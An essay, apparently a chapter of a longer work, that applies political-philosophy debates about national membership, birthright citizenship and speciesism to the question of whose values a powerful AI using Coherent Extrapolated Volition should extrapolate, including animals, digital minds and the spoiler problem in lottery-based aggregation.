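Goodin thinks that special duties are general duties that people have divided up because that works better. If hundreds of people on a beach see a swimmer drowning and all rush in, they will get in one another's way, and more may drown, so the beach has a lifeguard. Everyone had a duty to save the swimmer, and it became the lifeguard's because someone appointed her. Hospitals likewise give each patient a doctor instead of having every doctor divide their time equally among all the patients. For Goodin, Austria looks after Austrians because people do better when each has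 a particular state responsible for them. A common language may be a good reason to put people in the same state, much as strong swimming is a good reason to appoint someone as a lifeguard, but it does not create the duty.

If a hospital clerk admits a patient without putting her on any doctor's list, all the doctors become responsible for her. Goodin holds that, in the same way, someone whose assigned state cannot or will not protect her becomes the responsibility of all states together, though not of any one in particular. In practice, each state can then wait for another to act.

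Goodin argues that states may press their citizens' interests hard only if everyone has a competent protector, just as lawyers may fight as hard as they can for their clients only if everyone has a lawyer. Where a state has too few resources to look after its people, responsibility for them was badly assigned, and others should share resources or help to reorganize the state. He concludes that in the world as it is, giving priority to compatriots is often, and perhaps ordinarily, wrong.

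Critics object that, on this view, a poor country should perhaps volunteer to become a rich country's colony. Goodin replies that this would follow only if the poor country's people had no strong interest in national autonomy and the colonial power really served them. The reply is fair, but it concedes to nationalists that people care about who governs them, not only about how well they are governed. Anyone assigning people to states would therefore have to count self-government among their interests.

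### Self-rule at other people's expense

These arguments give a reason for some collective self-rule where a group wants it, and for some priority for its members in how the group spends its own resources. People often use them to defend much more. A father may pay for his daughter's violin lessons and not a stranger's, but he may not steal the stranger's violin. Austria may fund Austrian pensions before Romanian ones, but its duties to Austrians do not permit it to dry out Romanian fields to get cheaper electricity. Miller also holds that partiality toward compatriots is limited by duties to respect human rights and to deal fairly with outsiders.

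It is harder to say whether exclusion withholds a benefit or inflicts a harm. Refusing Chanda is closer to withholding a benefit if she has a good job in Lusaka, and closer to inflicting a harm if no other country will take her.

A claim to self-rule doesn't establish a right to exclude, because Scots and Ålanders govern much of their own lives without controlling who moves in from the rest of their state. Nationalists must also show that newcomers would weaken the members' ability to govern themselves or sustain their culture. Whether they would depends on how many come and how fast. Japan could admit ten thousand engineers a year with little effect on Japanese life, but not ten million. The argument therefore gives Canada little reason to refuse Chanda in particular. Canada can answer that the next applicant will say the same, which is a reason for a quota but not for a closed border.

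### Do special duties decide who belongs?

The claim that we owe more to our compatriots cannot on its own justify refusing someone membership, because if she joined she would be a compatriot too. Similarly, a rule that siblings must help one another doesn't tell us whether a stepbrother is a sibling. Existing members can still object that admitting her would burden them too much, but that objection rests on the burden rather than on special duties to compatriots.

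The reasons behind the duties do bear on membership, though they favour different people.

| Source of the duty | Guest worker who has paid taxes for ten years | Citizen with a severe disability who has never been able to work | Citizen who emigrated as a baby |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relationship itself | Yes, if she shares in the community's life | Yes | Only if she has kept up the tie |
| Strict reciprocity | Yes | No | No |
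| Living under the same state | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Assignment to a protector | No, her home state is responsible | Yes | Yes |

Of these reasons, only assignment clearly favours the emigrant over the guest worker, even though only the emigrant is a citizen. Anyone choosing the members for a national AI model would have to say which reason they were relying on.

Being owed protection does not entitle someone to a vote either. The lifeguard must rescue tourists as well as residents, even though tourists cannot vote for the town council that appointed her.

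## If birthplace is arbitrary, is species?

Special duties to compatriots presuppose that we know who our compatriots are. Birth decides this for nearly everyone, and many critics of national membership object that birth is a morally arbitrary criterion. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody deserves to have been born in one country rather than another.
2. Facts that people do not deserve should not fix their basic entitlements.
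3. Membership of a country is a basic entitlement, because people's rights and prospects depend so heavily on it.
4. So birthplace should not fix who is a member of which country.

This argument may also undermine the view that the demos should include all humans and only humans, since nobody deserves to have been born human either.

### Feudal rank and inherited estates

Carens (1987), in *Aliens and Citizens*, called citizenship of a rich Western democracy "the modern equivalent of feudal privilege", a comparison that Bauböck disputes. Babies born in Vienna and Lusaka have done nothing to earn their places, just as the sons of lords and serfs had done nothing to earn theirs.

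Carens borrows a thought experiment about fairness from Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, race, sex or talents. Carens adds nationality to that list. He argues that people would insist on freedom to migrate, as they would on freedom of religion, because it might prove essential to their plans. They would accept limits only on good evidence that unlimited immigration would damage public order. This conclusion is about movement and leaves separate states in place, so it would let Chanda settle in Canada but wouldn't give her a Canadian vote while she lived in Zambia.

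The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar compares citizenship with inherited property instead. In *The Worth of Citizenship in an Unequal World* (2007), she points out that about 97% of people get their citizenship by birth. Some countries give it to babies born on their territory and others to the babies of citizens. She thinks neither rule is fairer, since a baby doesn't choose her birthplace or her parents. An American by birth who moves away for good keeps her citizenship, while an immigrant who has built a life in the United States must apply for it and swear allegiance.

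In her later book, *The Birthright Lottery*, Shachar compares inherited citizenship to the entail, an old legal device that kept an estate in one family by preventing each heir from selling it or leaving it to anyone else. A review for the Carnegie Council objects that a landowner can exclude her fellow citizens, whereas citizenship excludes only non-citizens and also creates the group that governs itself. Muñiz-Fraticelli, in *What Justice Entails*, also finds the comparison less illuminating than Shachar intends. But babies inherit very unequal prospects whether or not the comparison works. Shachar proposes a modest remedy. She expects states to go on choosing their members, but argues that people who inherit citizenship in rich countries should help pay for development in poorer ones.

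*Transnational Capitalism and Feudal Privilege* (Blog of the APA, 2021) accepts Carens's conclusion but argues that he failed to identify what makes the present system like a feudal one. The criticism is fair, because much of what was wrong with feudalism was the power lords had over serfs. If kings had awarded lordships by examination instead of by birth, serfs would still have had to work a lord's land and obey his court.

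### How much depends on the country

The claim that people's prospects depend heavily on their country is partly empirical, and the economist Branko Milanovic tested it in *Global Inequality of Opportunity* using household surveys from 118 countries, most from around 2008. He divided each country's people into a hundred income groups and measured how well the country's average income and level of inequality predicted each group's income. Together they accounted for about two-thirds of the variation, or 61% when he gave populous countries more weight. After he adjusted for prices, the poorest 1% of Germans had about $2,200 a year, and roughly 60% of Chinese people had less than that. He measured where people live rather than where they were born, but nearly everyone lives in their country of birth.

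Asia has grown much richer since then. *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020* (Milanovic, 2024) estimates that if everyone had earned their own country's average income, 81% of global income inequality would have remained in 1988 and 55% in 2018. *The present and future of global inequality* (Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman, 2026) finds a similar trend in what people spend, and projects that differences within countries will make up more than half of global spending inequality by the mid-2030s. But the gaps between regions remain very large. The World Inequality Lab (2025) estimates that the average person in North America and Oceania earns about 13 times as much as the average person in Sub-Saharan Africa.

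Country of birth therefore matters less than it did, though still a great deal. As countries become more alike, a larger share of the remaining inequality is between people in the same country. Some of that inequality comes from the families people were born into, which they deserve no more than their country of birth.

### Undeserved parents

A child has a claim to her own parents' care that the child next door does not have, and hardly anyone thinks this unjust in itself. Nobody earned two working kidneys, but people who have two may keep both even when others need one. Defenders of birthright membership can accept that birthplace is undeserved and use such cases to deny the second premise, that undeserved facts should not fix basic entitlements. Nozick argued more generally that someone can be entitled to a thing without deserving everything that led to her having it.

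This defeats the second premise as it stands, but it doesn't make every undeserved advantage acceptable. Societies that let parents favour their own children also tax inheritances and run schools for everyone. A better premise would be that an undeserved fact may fix basic entitlements only if there is a good reason to let it do so, including a reason we can give the people who do worse as a result. The rule that parents look after their own children passes this test, because children generally do better under it, provided someone looks after orphans.

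Registering babies as citizens also passes, for the reasons Bauböck gives. But those reasons don't justify making one citizenship worth far more than another, or turning Chanda away thirty years later. States could meet the objection by narrowing the gaps between them or opening their borders, neither of which would require a demos of all humanity.

### From birthplace to species

Carens starts from the premise that all human beings are free and equal moral persons. He adds that this status doesn't depend on what someone believes. The white racists who demonstrated in Forsyth County, Georgia, in 1987 rejected racial equality but kept their own claim to equal treatment. If the status doesn't depend on birthplace, race or belief, a critic can ask why it should depend on species. The philosopher Mark Rowlands has argued that people choosing fair principles should not know whether they will be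 human, because nobody earned being human either.

One answer is that a person could have been born elsewhere but could not have belonged to another species. Chanda's mother might have given birth in Toronto, but no pig could have been a human, so the pig was not unlucky to be born a pig. However, many philosophers think that Chanda could not have had different parents and still been Chanda. If an advantage were fair whenever its holder could not have lacked it, a caste system in which children inherit their parents' rank would also be fair.

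Singer made the best-known case against favouring our own species in his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*. He used the psychologist Richard Ryder's word *speciesism* for a bias towards the interests of one's own species over those of others, and compared it with racism and sexism. He holds that similar interests count equally whoever has them, so if a pig and a child suffer equally, their suffering matters equally. Humans' greater intelligence doesn't justify giving their suffering more weight, because newborns and people with very severe cognitive disabilities reason less well than an adult chimpanzee, and hardly anyone thinks their pain matters less.

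Singer argues for equal consideration of interests, which can call for very different treatment. He remarks that dogs cannot vote, so it makes no sense to talk about their right to vote. His argument is about whose interests count, and it would bear on who belongs to the demos only if animals needed a vote to have their interests considered.

### Taking the human side

In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams rejected the comparison with racism. He argued that things matter to us as humans, and that the universe has no point of view from which we could matter more. He observed that racists usually feel a need to justify themselves and make false claims about the people they look down on, whereas the fact that someone is human seems to be a good reason to help her without any further claim. He imagined fair-minded aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and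 thought the right question for a human who agreed with them would be which side she was on.

Singer objected that people say the same in racial and national conflicts. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to limit the demos to humans. If loyalty to one's own group needs no justification, a nationalist can side with Austrians as readily as Williams sides with humans. Williams could answer that humans justify things to one another, and that a Zambian can take part in this as well as an Austrian. But then membership in the demos would depend on the ability to give and weigh reasons, which some nonhumans might have.

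His example is also about survival. Someone can refuse to let aliens destroy her species and still think that a pig's suffering matters more than the price of meat.

### The cow and the deer

Kymlicka and Donaldson, who want politics to adapt to citizens with cognitive disabilities, extend membership to some animals in their 2011 book *Zoopolis*. They base their argument on animals' relationships with humans rather than on animals' intelligence. Over thousands of years, people bred cows, dogs and chickens to live with humans and depend on them, and most of these animals now have no other society to return to. Kymlicka and Donaldson conclude that domesticated animals belong to our societies and should be citizens, which would make a dairy cow in Austria an Austrian citizen. They would treat wild animals, such as deer, more like foreign nations with their own territory, and pigeons and city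 foxes as residents who may stay without being full members.

Their argument is close to Bauböck's stakeholder principle, although he rejects their argument. Austrian law affects how much room the cow has, how long she can stay with her calf and how she dies, so her well-being depends on Austria more completely than most Austrians' does. The cow's claim is weaker on autonomy and self-government, which Bauböck's principle also includes. A vet who interprets her behaviour is using his own judgement, so calling the result her share in making the law would be misleading. But her interests still need protection from people who profit from her. Parliament could appoint someone to speak for farm animals whenever it revised the rules on farming, without claiming that the cow had taken part in the decision.

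### A line around all humans and nothing else

Defenders of the species boundary would not need to appeal to loyalty if they could find a morally important feature that all humans have and nothing else does. The table tests five candidate features. The digital mind is a hypothetical program that reasons, makes plans and wants things.

| Criterion | Newborn baby | Adult chimpanzee | Digital mind |
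|---|---|---|---|
| Can weigh reasons and answer for her choices | No | Only slightly | Yes |
| Can do so now, or normally will later | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wants things | Yes, in a simple way | Yes | Yes |
| Belongs to a kind whose adults normally weigh reasons | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Is biologically human | Yes | No | No |

Requiring an ability to weigh reasons excludes babies. Counting future abilities includes most of them, but not a child too severely disabled to ever weigh reasons. Requiring an ability to want things fits extrapolated volition best, because the AI would have nothing to extrapolate from a being without wants. This criterion includes nearly all living humans, but also chimpanzees, pigs and probably fish.

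A better criterion is whether an individual belongs to a kind whose adults normally weigh reasons. This includes a child whose disability prevents her from weighing reasons, and may explain why her inability is a misfortune and a pig's is not. It would also include intelligent extraterrestrials. But the philosopher James Rachels imagined a chimpanzee who somehow learned to read and speak English. It would be odd to refuse her a university place because chimpanzees in general cannot read, and perhaps equally odd to decide what any individual is owed by what others of her kind can do.

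Being biologically human is the only trait shared by all humans and nothing else, and citing it merely restates the boundary. A defender of the boundary can still treat humanity as a rough proxy for more important features, much as a voting age of 18 is a proxy for maturity. But a proxy needs correcting when it excludes someone who has the important feature.

### Why CEV leaves out mammals

Yudkowsky's article on Arbital gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out of CEV's extrapolation base.

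- **Possible error.** Designers who think mammals deserve a place might be wrong, and including them could make the mistake permanent. If the designers are right, humanity's extrapolated volition will take care of animals anyway.
- **Alien preferences.** Extrapolated animals might want terrible things. In Yudkowsky's example, they outvote humans and choose a world where they rule over other, suffering animals.
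- **Fairness among people.** Someone who wants animals protected can spend some of her own influence on protecting them. The programmers have no particular reason to give her cause a head start over the wishes of Alice, who doesn't care about animals.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that possible error and alien preferences are equally good reasons for extrapolating only the people who build the AI. The builders might be wrong to include everybody else, and if they are right, their own extrapolated volitions could include everybody later. Other people's volitions might also contain horrors. As a safeguard, he suggests letting the builders' extrapolated volition veto the result of extrapolating humanity, but a similar veto could guard against horrors in the volitions of animals.

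His case for excluding other mammals therefore rests on fairness among people. They don't sponsor the project or allow it to go ahead, and they won't get angry if they think others are taking over the world. He says much the same about intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, whose volitions might be as alien as a parasitic wasp's and who, like the dead, are not here to protest.

But babies and uncontacted tribes take no part in the political process either. Yudkowsky includes them partly because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead ones. He adds that they will live in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that "all living people" is a simple line to agree on. Pigs may live in that future too, and many people would take offence on their behalf. A simple line may be easier to agree on, but that doesn't show that pigs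 matter less.

The same article considers a case in which 90% of extrapolated humanity would happily own artificial people as slaves. The builders' extrapolated volition could reject that result, and the AI would then repeat the extrapolation without anyone who would disregard others if given unchecked power. This might prevent the slavery, but the AI would still not extrapolate the artificial people's own volitions, and they would depend on the builders being kinder than most of humanity.

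### Extrapolating every sentient being

Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes extrapolating the volitions of all sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences. He compares CEV with two hypothetical proposals, one that extrapolates only the volition of the AI company's chief executive and one that extrapolates only the volitions of men. After enough reflection, men might care about women's interests as much as their own, but Moret thinks we would still reject the second proposal because women would suffer if men didn't. He thinks animals would be at greater risk under CEV, since people care less about animals than about one another, and factory farming shows how much suffering they will cause for the taste of meat.

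He also expects the harm to be greater. An AI that served only humans might spread wildlife and its suffering to other planets. It might also run huge numbers of simulations containing digital minds, which could suffer without anyone noticing and would be easy to copy. He would therefore include any being with more than a negligible chance of being sentient.

This creates a new problem, because the AI could manufacture billions of easily satisfied minds and then serve them instead of everyone else. Moret proposes that the AI act at each moment on the volitions of the beings that exist then. New minds would join the base once they existed, but the volitions already in it would guide the decision whether to create them.

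Moret answers the objection about alien preferences by arguing that a predator's victims would be in the extrapolation base too, and that few desires are stronger than the desire to escape agony. That is plausible for agony, but chickens outnumber people by about three to one, and if every volition had equal weight, theirs might prevail on matters unrelated to suffering. Moret accepts that we have no idea what a squirrel would want after extrapolation, but he doesn't think this is enough to exclude squirrels.

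His comparison with men is weaker here. A woman could probably recognize herself in a better-informed version of herself. An extrapolated chicken would need abilities that no chicken has ever had, and it is hard to say in what sense its conclusions would still be the chicken's. The case of Fred the hunter-gatherer raised a milder version of this doubt. An AI could avoid the problem by giving weight to a chicken's present pain and comfort, without extrapolating anything. CEV's initial design has no such rule, so the chicken would depend on what extrapolated humans wanted for it.

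Moret also doubts whether anyone should try to build his version. An AI that valued digital minds but misjudged their suffering might create enormous numbers of miserable ones, which an AI that placed no value on them would be less likely to do. People who prefer a human base might also fight the proposal, and animals could end up worse off than if nobody had proposed it.

### Where the species boundary holds

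The species boundary is easiest to defend for votes. A voter needs to be able to understand what she is voting on and respond to other people's arguments, and no nonhuman animal can do that. Being human is therefore a good reason to treat someone differently here, even though nobody earns it. Babies can't do it yet, and democracies don't let them vote. Birthplace has no similar justification, since Chanda could follow a Canadian election as well as most Canadians. It is therefore consistent to say that nationality is an arbitrary limit on the demos but species is not, at least among animals. Digital minds are harder to exclude on this ground because AI systems can already discuss a ballot question. The case against giving them votes has to rest on something else, such as doubt about whether they have interests of their own or the ease of copying them before an election.

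The species boundary is much harder to defend against Singer's charge of speciesism. An animal's pain is no less severe because the animal can't vote, and although loyalty to humans might justify rescuing a child before a pig, it doesn't justify ignoring the pig.

The reason for limiting votes to humans does not apply to an extrapolation base, because its members don't have to understand or do anything. Extrapolation may not make sense for a chicken, which gives some support to a human-only base, but that doubt is weaker for a chimpanzee and weaker still for a digital mind that can already reflect on what it wants. Yudkowsky's other reason is that animals cannot object or withdraw their support. Anyone who rejects a national base because nobody deserves their birthplace should be wary of this argument, since most Zambians have no power over an American AI project either, and a defender of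 the species-wide base would not exclude them for that.

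## Does equal concern for everyone require a species-wide base?

People who reject a national base often do so because they believe that every human being matters equally. They need a further premise to conclude that an AI should extrapolate everyone's values, because someone can believe that an Austrian matters no more than a Zambian and still want institutions that each serve only some people.

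### Equal concern and world institutions

In 1992 the philosopher Thomas Pogge described *moral cosmopolitanism* as combining three ideas. Individual people are what ultimately matters, rather than families, nations or states. Every living person matters equally in this way. Each person should matter to everyone, not only to compatriots. Pogge contrasted this with a legal cosmopolitanism that would make everyone a citizen of a single world republic. The political theorist Charles Beitz drew a similar contrast in 1994. For him, moral cosmopolitanism is about how to justify institutions, which must be acceptable when everyone's interests count equally. *Institutional cosmopolitanism* adds that political institutions should themselves be global.

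Suppose a woman cares as much about a sick child in Lusaka as about one in Oslo. She may still want Zambia and Norway to have separate health ministries, because Zambian officials know which roads flood and which languages the nurses need. Equal concern gives her a reason to demand that Norway help pay for Zambian clinics, but not a reason to merge the ministries. Goodin's argument about lifeguards has the same structure. Pogge himself rejected a world state and wanted to spread authority among political units of many sizes, with none of them dominant.

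Equal concern could therefore favour either one AI that extrapolates the values of eight billion people or two hundred national AIs bound by treaties, depending on which would be better for people. But separation can go too far. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues for spreading power as widely as possible, but warns against a world of millions of independent polities, where each would prefer the others to contribute to shared goods and nobody could compel it to do so.

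### Who decides, and how

*Who Should Decide?* separates three questions: who should make a decision, how they should make it, and what they should decide. Suppose Marc is giving money to charity. The choice is his because the money is his, but he should choose by considering how much good each charity would do. Equal concern mostly addresses how to decide. It requires decision-makers to give everyone's interests the same weight, but leaves open who the decision-makers should be.

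The chapter treats democracy as one answer to the question of who decides, not as an ultimate value. On this view, elections and universal suffrage are justified when they serve other values, such as equality, peace, security and respect for rights. Introducing elections and universal suffrage in a country whose people deeply distrust one another may damage those values. Who takes part in a decision should therefore depend on the values each practice serves. For example, a teacher sets her own exam because this tends to produce fairer exams, while a university may let a whole department or a small committee choose a new lecturer, depending on what works there.

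The chapter's author, an Italian living in Britain in 2016, arguably had more at stake in that year's American presidential election than in the referendum on leaving the European Union, but felt more wronged by exclusion from the referendum. One reason was that Britain was changing the terms on which EU citizens had moved there. Another was that Britain could easily have let long-term residents vote, whereas an American election open to everyone affected would be unworkable. This practical reason is much weaker for an extrapolation base, because including people in it doesn't require holding an election. Someone who would never give the world a vote in American elections could still want an AI to extrapolate the world's people, if some value behind the project was a reason to include them.

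*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* summarizes the worry that an AI could cause disaster by overlooking even a small part of what humans value, so it should take in everything that at least one human brain values. Extrapolating from a single person, such as one Norwegian, would satisfy that requirement, so accuracy about human values isn't enough to justify a species-wide base.

### Weighing people's welfare without extrapolating them

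Suppose Norway builds an AI that extrapolates only Norwegians, but its designers instruct it to give everyone's welfare equal weight. It might build clinics in Lusaka before swimming pools in Oslo. Yudkowsky grants that declining to extrapolate other people "isn't the same as saying we shouldn't care" about them.

The difficulty is knowing what is good for people. Norwegians might sincerely think that a family of Mongolian herders would be better off in a warm flat near a school, and the herders might disagree even after living in one. To benefit the herders, the AI would have to extrapolate them too, working out what they would want if they understood the choice. But it could use the result as evidence about their welfare without giving them a share in its decisions, much as a doctor can ask what a patient cares about without letting the patient set the hospital's budget.

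Under this arrangement, the Norwegians would still decide for everybody many questions that welfare alone does not answer, such as whether humanity should spread to other planets.

In ordinary politics, people without a vote also have to worry that voters will neglect them. An AI that reliably gave everyone's welfare equal weight would not neglect anyone, so this reason for including everyone is weaker for an AI than for a parliament. It becomes strong again if the designers write the rule badly, or if the Norwegians' extrapolated volition can repeal it.

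A defender of the species-wide base therefore has to complete this argument:

1. Every living person matters equally.
2. *A further premise connects mattering equally with being extrapolated.*
3. So the AI should extrapolate every living person.

The missing premise could be based on the AI's power over everyone, the symmetry between rival programmers, peace, or the simplicity of including all living people.

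### Living under the same AI

James objected to Abizadeh's argument about borders on the grounds that a Zambian at home is beyond the reach of American police, but nobody would be beyond the reach of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky suggests that CEV might set a few background rules for the whole world, which would work more like laws of nature than legislation. His example of such a rule today is that people age, weaken and die. If an AI changed that rule, the change would affect Chanda wherever she went. She would meet even James's narrow test for a vote, since she could never leave the AI's reach and had not chosen to come under its power.

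The premise is true only of an AI with that much power. A model that answers Estonians' tax questions has a little power over Estonian taxpayers and none over Chanda. A harder case is an AI that a government uses only at home but could use against its neighbours. On Honohan's account of domination, the neighbours already have a complaint, because they depend on that government's restraint. But a treaty with inspections might address their complaint better than including them in the extrapolation base.

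Extrapolation also falls short of what the border argument requires, because CEV is closer to Abizadeh's enlightened autocrat than to a democracy. Strictly speaking, then, people's subjection to an AI is a reason to give them a vote on whether to switch it on and what limits to give it. A species-wide base would be a partial substitute where such a vote is impossible.

*Who Should Decide?* questions whether even a vote makes power legitimate. Suppose a neighbourhood votes for an expensive scheme to beautify its streets. A resident who never cared about the scheme and did not vote hardly seems obliged to pay just because she could have voted. Chanda would have even less obligation to accept what the AI did just because she had a one-in-eight-billion share in its extrapolation. But leaving her out would still wrong her. If an AI governs everyone but extrapolates only some people's values, its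 designers need a reason they could give to the rest, and nationality is a poor one.

### Advice to a hostile programmer

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote a superintelligence. In his answer, he imagines unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers who fear their own mistakes. They ask what they would tell an atheist American Jew building such an AI, to stop him from ruining the future of Islam. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless. They need advice he might accept, and they can persuade him by pointing out that he would want them to follow it too. Since they can't tell him to extrapolate only Muslims' values, they tell him to extrapolate everyone's. Yudkowsky asks himself what he would advise them, and follows the same advice.

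He describes this as deleting the adviser's name. Anyone may tell him what to do with the AI, as long as the advice isn't "give the world to me".

A rule can name nobody and still exclude people, as "extrapolate your own compatriots" and "extrapolate whoever paid for the project" do. An American would reject both as advice to al-Qaeda because she would have to live under the resulting AI. But if each AI could act only within its own country, she might gladly tell Saudi programmers to extrapolate Saudis and leave America alone. The symmetry argument therefore supports a species-wide base only for an AI that will govern everyone. For weaker AIs, it may support an agreement not to interfere.

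Advisers could disagree even about a world-governing AI. A billionaire might recommend weighting people by wealth, and might accept this rule from his enemies as long as he was richer than them. To rule out his advice, Yudkowsky would have to delete the adviser's wealth as well as his name, and then presumably his education, religion and strength. The result is close to the thought experiment that Carens borrowed from Rawls. That is no problem for someone who already accepts equal concern, but it gives the billionaire no new reason to do so.

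### Giving people less to fight over

If China expected an American AI to extrapolate only Americans' values, it would have a reason to sabotage the project or to finish its own first. If both countries' AIs were going to extrapolate everyone's values, which one came first would matter less. Yudkowsky compares this to a dispute between two scientists over the mass of the electron. Each would object to programming the other's figure into an AI, and both would object to a compromise figure. But they could agree to let the AI work out the answer from the evidence, especially if neither knew yet what it would be.

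The comparison is imperfect because an electron has the same mass whoever measures it, whereas Yudkowsky admits that different people's extrapolated volitions may disagree. Each side would then care how large its share was. A comment below his article argues that the natural way to prevent a fight is to give everyone enough influence that they have no reason to start one. Equal weights would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator. For example, Americans are about 4% of the world's population but control far more than 4% of advanced AI.

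One reply is that AI could make the world so rich that a small share would be worth more than a large share is now. The commenter accepts this for people who only want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens to the rest of the world. If one group wants a continent left as wilderness and another wants to fill it with cities, no amount of wealth will satisfy both.

Peace is therefore a reason to include everyone who could wreck the project, and to weight them partly by their power. This is very different from equal concern, because it would give Chanda very little and an uncontacted tribe nothing. Equal shares become more attractive to powerful people when they don't know who will build the AI first, because a guaranteed share may be better than gambling on winning. This incentive weakens as one project pulls ahead.

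### Five ways to weight people

A *focal point*, or Schelling point, is an option that people settle on because it stands out to all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place, and many chose Grand Central Station. Yudkowsky thinks "the people who are still alive" stands out similarly, because it is simple and includes everyone in the current political process. The commenter below his article lists five rival weightings and doubts that any of them is a strong focal point.

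| Weighting | Who might propose it | What people would have to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each living person | A democrat | When a person's life begins and ends |
| Equal weight for every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate | An advocate for animals | Which creatures those are |
| Weight according to current influence | A rich person | How to measure influence |
| Equal weight for every human who has ever lived | Someone old-fashioned | How to extrapolate people who left no records |
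| Weight for the people who would have existed in future generations | Someone with many children | Which future to assume |

Equal weight for all living people leaves the least to settle, which gives some support to Yudkowsky. But the list omits the option of keeping existing borders and letting each country have its own AI, which may stand out even more. Diplomats are also used to giving each state one vote, as in the United Nations General Assembly, where Tuvalu and India have one each.

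Simplicity doesn't make a weighting fair, either. The commenter imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and trying to treat people decently. The dictator could divide all resources equally among living people or leave them where they are, and people could justifiably object to either choice. Someone who believes in equal concern will usually prefer equal shares because they are equal, not because they stand out. Focal points help more when people who already want equal shares need to agree on smaller questions, such as whether to include children under ten.

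### How one percent could take everything

All four candidates assume that a place in the base is worth having, but its value depends on how the AI combines people's volitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an imaginary parliament for reconciling conflicting moral theories. In a version for CEV, each person would have a delegate who bargains with the others, and if the delegates failed to agree, a lottery would make one of them dictator. This looks fair, since everyone has the same chance.

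Cederborg, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that this rule rewards people for wanting to hurt others. Suppose 1% of people are spoilers, who genuinely want everyone else to suffer. Count an empty future as 0 for an ordinary person, the best future as +1, and the worst that a spoiler would do to her as −100, because the same resources can produce far more suffering than happiness. Even if every other dictator would give her the best future, her expected result from the lottery is

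0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

She would do better to accept 0, so the spoilers can demand that the AI use all the world's resources their way in return for not hurting anyone. In a 2023 note added to his article, Yudkowsky accepted the point as more than enough reason not to start from such a lottery. He said that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

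A bounded base would not avoid the problem, because the problem depends on the proportion of spoilers, not their number. If 1% of Norwegians were spoilers, they could make the same demand of other Norwegians. In a group of five with one sadist, the harm would need to be only slightly more than four times as great as the benefit.

People who replied to Cederborg's post raised two doubts. The first was that true fanatics are rare, and that people who favour eternal torture are confused and would change their minds on reflection. Rarity does help, because if only one person in a million were a spoiler, the harm would have to be about a million times the benefit before spoilers could take everything. Cederborg answers that in any population, the rule would still give the most extra influence to whoever was most determined to hurt others. The second doubt was that states with strong armies would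 never accept such a deal, since they could use force instead. That makes the lottery less likely to be adopted, but it doesn't help people without an army.

Majority rule would take away the spoilers' advantage but endanger minorities. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers AIs that must choose any option that would beat every other in a one-to-one vote. If 51% of people agree about everything, whatever they want wins every such vote, including what they want done to the other 49%.

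Cederborg traces both dangers to a more general fault. Steve, an ordinary person, has one volition among billions. The AI may adopt other people's wishes about him, and he has no meaningful influence over which ones, so he has no particular reason to expect that it will help him rather than hurt him. Cederborg thinks everyone in the base should have meaningful influence over which wishes about them the AI adopts, and notes that this would not privilege Steve, since everyone else could have it too.

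One version of this safeguard, suggested in the discussion of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, would have the AI count a wish about Steve only if it expresses concern for his well-being or if he would approve of counting it. The first condition is too loose, because an inquisitor who wants to punish Steve to save his soul may be sincerely concerned for him. Always requiring Steve's approval would protect him better, but it could also let him block wishes he should not be able to, such as his victims' wish that someone stop him.

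The same rule could protect people outside the base. An AI with only Norwegians in its base could refuse to act on any of their wishes about Chanda unless she would approve. It would have to extrapolate her to find out, but only on matters that concerned her. She could then block what Norwegians wanted done to her, but she would have no say in what kind of world they all lived in.

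## What the arguments for bounded membership imply for an AI

Song, Miller and Bauböck wrote about people who vote, argue and pay taxes together. Members of an extrapolation base need not do any of these things, so some of the reasons for a bounded demos don't apply when an AI works out what people want. Others still apply, but several of these are reasons to limit what the AI can do rather than whose volitions it extrapolates.

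### When nobody has to vote

Song expects a global electorate to make inequalities of money, knowledge and motivation harder to overcome. But an AI that extrapolated the values of the cleaner with two jobs would work out what she would want if she had read and understood the tax bill, and could give her the same weight as the banker. Adding people to the base would shrink her share, but it wouldn't discourage her from taking part, because she wouldn't need to do anything to be counted.

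Solidarity also matters less for an AI. Voters need it to compromise and to pay taxes that benefit strangers, but an AI can combine the volitions of people who dislike one another. Whether it would find more agreement within one country than across humanity is a separate empirical question, though it might.

Song's objection to an electorate that changes with every decision still partly applies to an AI. The AI could identify the people the Danube dam would affect without a fight over the voters' list, but someone would still have to write the rule for identifying them. Miller's point about one-off voters also applies to a Romanian farmer whose values the AI extrapolated only for the dam decision. Both points favour a fixed base, but they don't favour a national one over a global one, because "everyone now alive" is about as fixed as "the citizens of Austria".

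A base has no representatives, but her argument about them can be applied to the AI's operators, who could alter the AI or lie about its results. If the Norwegian government ran the AI, Norwegians could vote it out at the next election, but nobody answers to all of humanity in that way. This may be the best state-based argument for a national base, because the people whose values an AI follows ought to be able to dismiss those who run it. But voters would find it hard to check an extrapolation, which may differ by design from what they want now. A Norwegian who disliked the result couldn't easily tell whether the operators had cheated or the extrapolation reflected something she hadn't yet understood.

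### One AI for humanity and one state for humanity

If an AI made the decisions, people would still need Song's common authority to define and enforce their rights. If the Norwegian tax office used an AI that discriminated against immigrants, a court could order the office to switch it off. The court could do this no matter whose values the AI extrapolated, so the need for enforcement is a reason to keep AIs under some state's law, but not a reason to extrapolate only that state's citizens. A superintelligence that governed the world would have no court above it, so if most of extrapolated humanity wanted to disenfranchise a minority, as Yudkowsky concedes it might, the minority would have nobody to appeal to.

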